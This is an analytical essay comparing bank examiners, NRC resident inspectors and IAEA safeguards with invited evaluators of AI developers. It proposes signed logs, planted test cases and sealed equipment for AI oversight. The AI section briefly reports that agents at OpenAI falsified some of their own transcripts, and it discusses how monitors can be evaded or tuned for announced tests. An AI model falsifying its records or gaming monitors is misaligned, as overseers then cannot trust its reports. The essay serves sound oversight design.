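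Under American law, someone who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months in government can't take paid work at that bank for a year after leaving. OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors also has cooling-off periods, although its assessors have far fewer possible employers.

Suppose that over a long posting, an examiner becomes better at spotting serious problems but less willing to press the firm about them. The share of serious problems that the examiner both spots and pursues is the chance of spotting a problem multiplied by the chance of pursuing it once spotted.

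| Year at the firm | Chance of spotting a problem | Chance the examiner presses it | Problems pursued | Problems pursued if a distant office presses 95% of those spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 54% | 57% |
| 5 | 70% | 80% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 75% | 65% | 49% | 71% |

With these figures, the examiner is most useful around the fifth year, and annual rotation would be a mistake. The examiner can stay longer if someone elsewhere decides which problems to pursue. That arrangement depends on the examiner reporting every problem, so an examiner who has become too loyal to the firm can still undermine it by not reporting some. AI companies change so quickly that an evaluator's knowledge may go out of date sooner than a bank examiner's, but nobody has measured either effect at an AI company.

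### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has put more explicit effort into keeping resident staff objective. It meant its resident inspectors to be its "eyes and ears" at nuclear plants, with technical support from regional offices. In 1981 it decided to place at least one resident inspector at every site with a plant in operation or under construction, and by the end of 1982 it had residents at 82 sites.

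NRC regulations require a plant's operator to give inspectors the same access as regular employees, subject to identification and the usual security and safety rules. The operator must also provide free office space for the inspectors' exclusive use, so it can't withdraw the space after an unwelcome report. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

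Ethics rules bar NRC inspectors, their spouses and their minor children from owning shares in companies on the NRC's prohibited list, which covers much of the industry. The NRC has also traditionally limited an inspector to seven years at one plant.

The agency's instructions to managers, NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, set out how they should watch for a loss of objectivity:

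- The manager of a resident inspector should talk to them several times a week.
- A manager should watch each inspector at work on site at least once a year, if practicable, and must assess their objectivity in the annual performance review.
- Resident inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.
- Managers should check whether inspectors independently verify what the company tells them, when appropriate.

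The week at another plant lets inspectors see whether something that has come to seem normal at their own plant would be unacceptable there. The same instructions don't limit how long an inspector can work as a resident or at how many plants, so an inspector can spend a whole career as a resident at different companies' plants.

The NRC also watches for inspectors who are hostile to the company. It defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward the company, and tells senior managers to ask plant executives for feedback. Asking for feedback is fair to a company with an unreasonable inspector, but it also lets the company complain about a strict one. The instructions partly guard against this by requiring senior managers to confirm that a complaint is valid before acting on it.

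The NRC (2026) has resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities spread their late-night and weekend inspections across different days and working conditions. It also normally has a new permanent resident inspector overlap with the old one for about three months. Without the overlap, each new inspector would rely on the company to explain its own history.

Rotation can also waste expertise. In a survey reported in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, 19% of respondents felt that the NRC did not properly consider expertise and experience when assigning residents to sites. The article, written by a former NRC instructor, describes a student with 30 years of experience on one type of reactor whom the NRC sent to learn about another.

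### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, defended a new rule that restricts which problems US bank regulators can raise as supervisory criticisms or pursue through enforcement. He argued that the rule focuses oversight without weakening it, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent limits on examiners because they could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI.

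The regulators' joint council has also proposed to reshape CAMELS, the system that rates a bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) described the proposal and related policies as preparing a "sea change" in how banks and supervisors work. The Federal Reserve completed a new structure for its supervision division in June 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

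A narrower rule could improve examiners' work if it stops them from spending months on paperwork errors. It could also discourage them from raising a problem before it causes losses, when the evidence is least certain. The JPMorgan examiners would have had to act at that stage to prevent most of the losses. If the rule makes it hard to issue early criticism, bank examiners will become somewhat more like invited evaluators, who can notice a danger but can't make the company address it.

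The NRC has kept its main protections for resident inspectors. It reissued the objectivity instructions in March 2025 and still listed that version as current on 28 August 2026 (NRC, 2026). It also updated its reactor inspection programme in July 2025 (NRC, *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program*, 2025). Recruitment is a continuing concern, and the NRC instructs staff to collect data on whether it can attract and keep residents (NRC, *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment*, 2025).

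### What invited AI evaluators lack

Resident bank and nuclear examiners have four protections that METR's team inside Anthropic and OpenAI's four outside assessors do not.

| Protection | Bank and nuclear examiners | Invited AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Legal access | The law entitles them to see the firm's premises and records | The developer decides what they can see |
| Public employer | They work for a public authority, which the firm can't stop funding | They work for a private organisation, often with the developer's equipment or free computing |
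| Power to sanction | Their agency can penalise the firm, restrict its business or shut it down | They can publish or report what they find, within the agreed terms |
| Guaranteed tenure | The firm can't end the examination or choose a different examiner | The developer can end the arrangement or decline to renew it |

The last protection covers the regulator more than the individual examiner. Goldman Sachs could not dismiss Segarra, but the New York Fed, which employed her, could. The New York Fed is also less separate from the banking industry than most public bodies are, because its member banks own its stock and elect six of its nine directors.

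Banks pay most of the OCC's costs and the nuclear industry pays most of the NRC's, so neither regulator relies mainly on taxpayers. Firms must pay these fees whatever the examiners find, so the fees put less pressure on examiners than free computing that a developer can withdraw. Independent AI evaluation still has no settled funding system, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

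Deborah Raji, who researches AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued that an independent body should decide who can evaluate AI companies, what evaluators can examine and who receives the results. She also criticised METR's close ties to AI developers and the near absence of rotation requirements, 凤凰网 reports. Joe Benton, a former Anthropic researcher, had recently joined METR to work on embedded evaluation. His knowledge of Anthropic would be valuable to METR, but a bank regulator would normally keep a new recruit away from their former employer for a time.

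Examiners with more power would still need rules to apply. Julie Andersen Hill pointed out that bank examiners work within a detailed legal framework, while nobody has written an equivalent for frontier AI.

### Dependence on the firm's staff and records

Even with these protections, examiners still rely on the firm's staff and records. A bank examiner learns about most trades from the bank's own reports, much as an AI evaluator learns about most training runs from the developer's logs. JPMorgan's examiners could have demanded details of the London portfolio at any time, but they had less reason to ask because the bank reported combined figures.

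Nuclear inspectors can also look at much of the plant directly, but not all of it. Resident inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a hole through the thick steel lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in March 2002, only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The NRC had let the plant run for several weeks past a proposed shutdown date, partly because it relied on the company's statements about its earlier inspections of the lid.

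Some of those statements were false. In 2006 the operating company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. A private evaluator could not have punished the company in a comparable way. But the penalty came almost four years after workers found the hole, and the inspectors had needed accurate records before then.

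## Nuclear inspectors who use the operator's equipment

Unlike the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is linked to the United Nations, checks that countries are not secretly diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each country declares what material it has and where, and the IAEA must decide for itself whether the declaration is true. At a large plant, it relies partly on instruments, laboratories and data lines that belong to the operator or the state.

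Independent measurement is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel to extract plutonium and uranium, because radiation keeps inspectors away from the material. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the IAEA's first inspection of such a plant, at West Valley in New York in 1969, where inspectors mostly watched the operator's measurements and wrote down readings from the operator's instruments. This could catch copying mistakes but not false readings from the instruments themselves. Later, at a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA learned that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the results left out any plutonium in undissolved fuel particles.

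Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. The Karlsruhe plant got about 300 kilograms of plutonium from 30 tonnes of fuel, and at the same rate Rokkasho would produce 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* gives 1 to 2% as a typical measurement uncertainty when inspectors take samples. If the errors all ran in the same direction, a 1% error would add up to 80 kilograms over a year at Rokkasho, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Accounting alone therefore can't establish whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. Johnson and Ehinger (2010) explain in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that continuous monitoring of the process became the centrepiece of the IAEA's approach at Rokkasho.

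### The operator as a potential adversary

Sharing equipment saves money and space, and it can reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. Under its standard agreements, the IAEA must also make full use of a state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) sets out the agency's conditions for sharing equipment.

The head of the IAEA's safeguards department has to approve each arrangement for inspectors to use an operator's equipment, and specialists have to look for ways to defeat the equipment. They assume an opponent with a government's resources who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. They also assume this opponent can make exact counterfeits of the casings. The IAEA then seals the equipment, and the operator can't open it or update its software without the agency.

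Operators often find this frustrating and ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the trust operators want would often let them alter the equipment or the data. Unless the IAEA's director general orders otherwise, the partner "must be viewed as a potential adversary." Because the rule applies to everyone, an inspector who insists on a seal isn't accusing anyone. An invited AI evaluator who asks for a similar check has no such rule to cite and may seem to question the developer's honesty.

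The data, like the equipment, need protection. The sensor, or electronics close to it, adds a digital signature to each reading. The signature shows which sensor produced the reading, when it did so, and whether anyone has changed the reading since. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) reports that at one or more sites, signed data travel over the host country's network and are stored on its computers. Any cable that carries unsigned data has to run inside conduit that reveals tampering. In one case, the designers had put the electronics far from the sensors without such conduit, so workers had to install several hundred metres of it in a finished plant.

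The operator also has to declare its own figures before seeing the IAEA's. Suppose a batch contains 10 kilograms of plutonium, but the agency's instrument happens to read 9.95. An operator who saw that reading first could remove 50 grams, declare 9.95 and match the agency's figure. About 160 such batches would yield 8 kilograms.

Inspectors can check an instrument with a sealed standard, such as a radioactive source of known strength. If the detector measures too little radiation, either the detector is faulty or something is blocking the radiation. The IAEA may ask to store its standards in a room under its own control, because an operator who could alter a standard could make a faulty instrument look accurate.

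Each system also needs a plan for restoring trust after a possible security breach. If shared equipment doesn't meet all the requirements, the parties have to agree on extra measures to compensate. The IAEA can still compare data from untrusted equipment with its other evidence.

### What inspectors share at Rokkasho

Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems for safeguards and about 70 surveillance cameras. Ehinger and Johnson describe 19 main systems and mark only one, a portable scale and detector for uranium bottles, as not for joint use. The IAEA shares most of the others with the Japanese state but not with the operator.

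| Equipment | Who owns or shares it | How inspectors protect their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges on the 12 most important tanks | The IAEA and the state | The gauges are separate from the operator's |
| Gauges on 80 other tanks | The operator, the IAEA and the state | Inspectors get a split signal from the operator's gauges and compare it with readings from connected tanks |
| Sampling system | The operator owns it; the IAEA and the state modified it | Inspectors' own detectors track each sample |
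| On-site laboratory | The IAEA and the state | Inspectors control the samples, instruments and software |
| Scale and detector for uranium bottles | The IAEA alone | An inspector picks the bottles at random |

Inspectors also took part in calibrating the tanks, which involves adding known amounts of liquid and recording what the gauge shows. They fully inspected three rounds of calibration for the most important tanks and watched at least one round for the next group. For the rest, they did their own calculations from the operator's data. The work was slow, and ranking the tanks let inspectors spend most of their effort where a false reading would matter most.

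The IAEA and Japan have run the On-Site Laboratory at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant together since 2005, according to Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA. It gives inspectors results without a long wait for samples to reach Austria. If it became unavailable, inspectors would use the operator's own laboratory instead. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023), who work for the operator, acknowledge in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* that the operator's laboratory was not built for safeguards work and that authenticating the samples and methods there is a challenge. Inspectors would therefore depend more on the operator just when they had lost their best independent check.

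Nobody yet knows how well these systems would work over years of full commercial operation. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports repeated delays in completing the plant.

### How inspectors would catch a false reading

Suppose 1,000 litres of solution containing 5 grams of plutonium per litre passes through three tanks. Inspectors have their own gauges on the first and last tanks, but the middle tank has only the operator's gauge. Someone drains off 50 litres on the way to the middle tank and makes that tank's gauge show 1,000 litres. This reading matches the amount that left the first tank, so nothing looks wrong yet. But the last tank then receives only 950 litres. The inspectors' gauges are accurate to about half a litre at this volume, so the shortfall is obvious. Their software compares such transfers automatically.

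A more careful thief would replace the missing 50 litres with acid. All the volumes would match, but the concentration would fall to 4.75 grams per litre, which inspectors could detect only by taking a sample. The sample travels to their laboratory through the operator's pneumatic tubes at about 20 metres a second, and the inspectors' detectors record when it passes and how long it takes. A 200-metre trip should take ten seconds, so if it takes a minute, someone may have stopped the sample and swapped it.

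A 5% fall in concentration is well above the usual uncertainty. If the thief had replaced only 5 litres, the concentration would have fallen by 0.5%, which inspectors could not reliably distinguish from ordinary error with one sample. They would be more likely to notice repeated thefts, because small losses in the same direction add up while random errors tend to cancel out.

At the end of the process, inspectors weigh each canister of plutonium-uranium powder empty and full, and detectors estimate how much plutonium it holds. A thief who falsified a tank reading would have to make it agree with all these later measurements.

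### Cost, late planning and limits on access

An international forum of more than 50 experts, which met from 1988 to 1992, preferred independent equipment but expected that cost and limited space would make sharing with the operator necessary. At Rokkasho, most of the shared systems originally had little or no protection against tampering, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. The IAEA gave up a plan to share the operator's instrument for measuring waste drums because it could not justify the cost of authenticating the instrument. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the monitoring equipment, though lack of space will always force some sharing.

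The IAEA started work on Rokkasho in 1987, while the plant was still being planned, but the IAEA couldn't yet specify what it needed. The operator's contracts then made changes difficult. During commissioning, testers found that metal sleeves in the tank that first measures dissolved fuel were trapping air and distorting the pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sleeves away at great expense, even though it had built and tested a full copy of the tank beforehand. The IAEA also started work on its own data collection system too late, which forced costly changes to the operator's reporting.

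At Tokai, an older Japanese plant, inspectors also had difficulty getting information about the process because the operator often considered it proprietary. For sensitive designs, the IAEA keeps the documents at the plant under seal, so that inspectors can consult them but nobody can secretly change them. At Rokkasho, the sampling machinery can't sample many tanks at once, and inspectors have to schedule samples well in advance. The operator sends out the vials according to that schedule, so it can learn which tanks the inspectors will check.

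The IAEA has tried to do better at J-MOX, a fuel factory on the same site. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes a joint committee, set up in 2006, that approves the design of shared equipment before anyone builds it. Even so, the IAEA was still working out in 2024 how to securely split the signal from one of the operator's instruments. Early planning also means that equipment bought for the plant may be out of date before the plant opens, because construction stopped after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and resumed on the main building only in 2022.

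### What AI examiners could borrow

These nuclear sources don't discuss AI, so the following list is an inference from the IAEA's practices.

| IAEA practice | Possible equivalent for AI | Tried on AI systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed equipment and secret keys | The examiner uses its own test machine and encryption keys | Partly. AISI and the US center can run downloadable models themselves, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers in Google's sealed test |
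| Signing data at the sensor | The computers running training or agents sign each log entry as they write it | Partly. Enclaves sign records of the software they load, but there is no known trial with training logs |
| Sealed standards and short-notice visits | The examiner inserts known test cases without warning | Partly. METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, but there is no known trial of unannounced cases |
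| Declaring before seeing the IAEA's data | The developer records its own results before seeing the examiner's | Partly. Anthropic wrote its 2025 risk report before METR reviewed it, but revised it during the review |
| Agreement at the design stage | The developer and examiner agree on access before training starts | No known example |

Signed logs would have helped at OpenAI, where agents falsified some of their own transcripts. The signing software would have to record commands and results directly, with a key the agents could not use, because a signature doesn't make an entry true.

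An examiner could use known test cases to judge how far to trust a tool the developer supplies. Suppose a developer's monitoring system has found 35 real incidents of misconduct. The examiner secretly adds 20 invented incidents to the records, and the system catches 14, or 70%. If real incidents are equally hard to spot, there were probably about 50 in total (35 ÷ 0.7), of which the system missed about 15. With only 20 test cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. That would put the total between about 40 and 76, a rough range but more useful than the developer's assurance that the monitor works well.

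An examiner could test the developer's scoring software in a similar way, with a model that anyone can download. If the model scores 60% on the examiner's own machine but 40% on the developer's, something in the developer's setup is probably lowering the score. Matching scores would be weaker evidence that the setup is sound, because the developer could still treat its own model differently.

Surprise matters because a developer who knows when the planted cases are coming can adjust the tool for that day. The IAEA uses both sealed standards and short-notice visits, but combining them into an unannounced test is part of the inference. To keep staff from shutting down a system over an invented attack, someone at the developer would probably have to know about the planted cases, but that person should not run the monitor.

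Early agreement may matter even more for AI than for nuclear plants. Workers at Rokkasho could cut away the faulty sleeves years later, but nobody can examine a checkpoint that the developer never saved. The main objection is that a nuclear plant runs for decades, while a developer may replace a model within months. That is a good reason to build logging and access into training software that the developer can reuse, instead of negotiating them for each model.

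### Plutonium can be weighed

The checks at Rokkasho work because plutonium does not disappear between tanks, so if less arrives than left, someone has to account for the difference. Laboratories in Japan and Austria can also measure the same sample and should get the same result, within a known margin.

Unlike nuclear material, a model's dangerous capability has no agreed unit and does not stay constant, since it can change with the prompt, the tools and the time the model has to work. Stealing a copy of the weights leaves the original intact, so comparing amounts before and after would not reveal the theft. Authentication can prove that a model scored 40% on a hacking test, but examiners could still disagree about whether a model with that score is dangerous.
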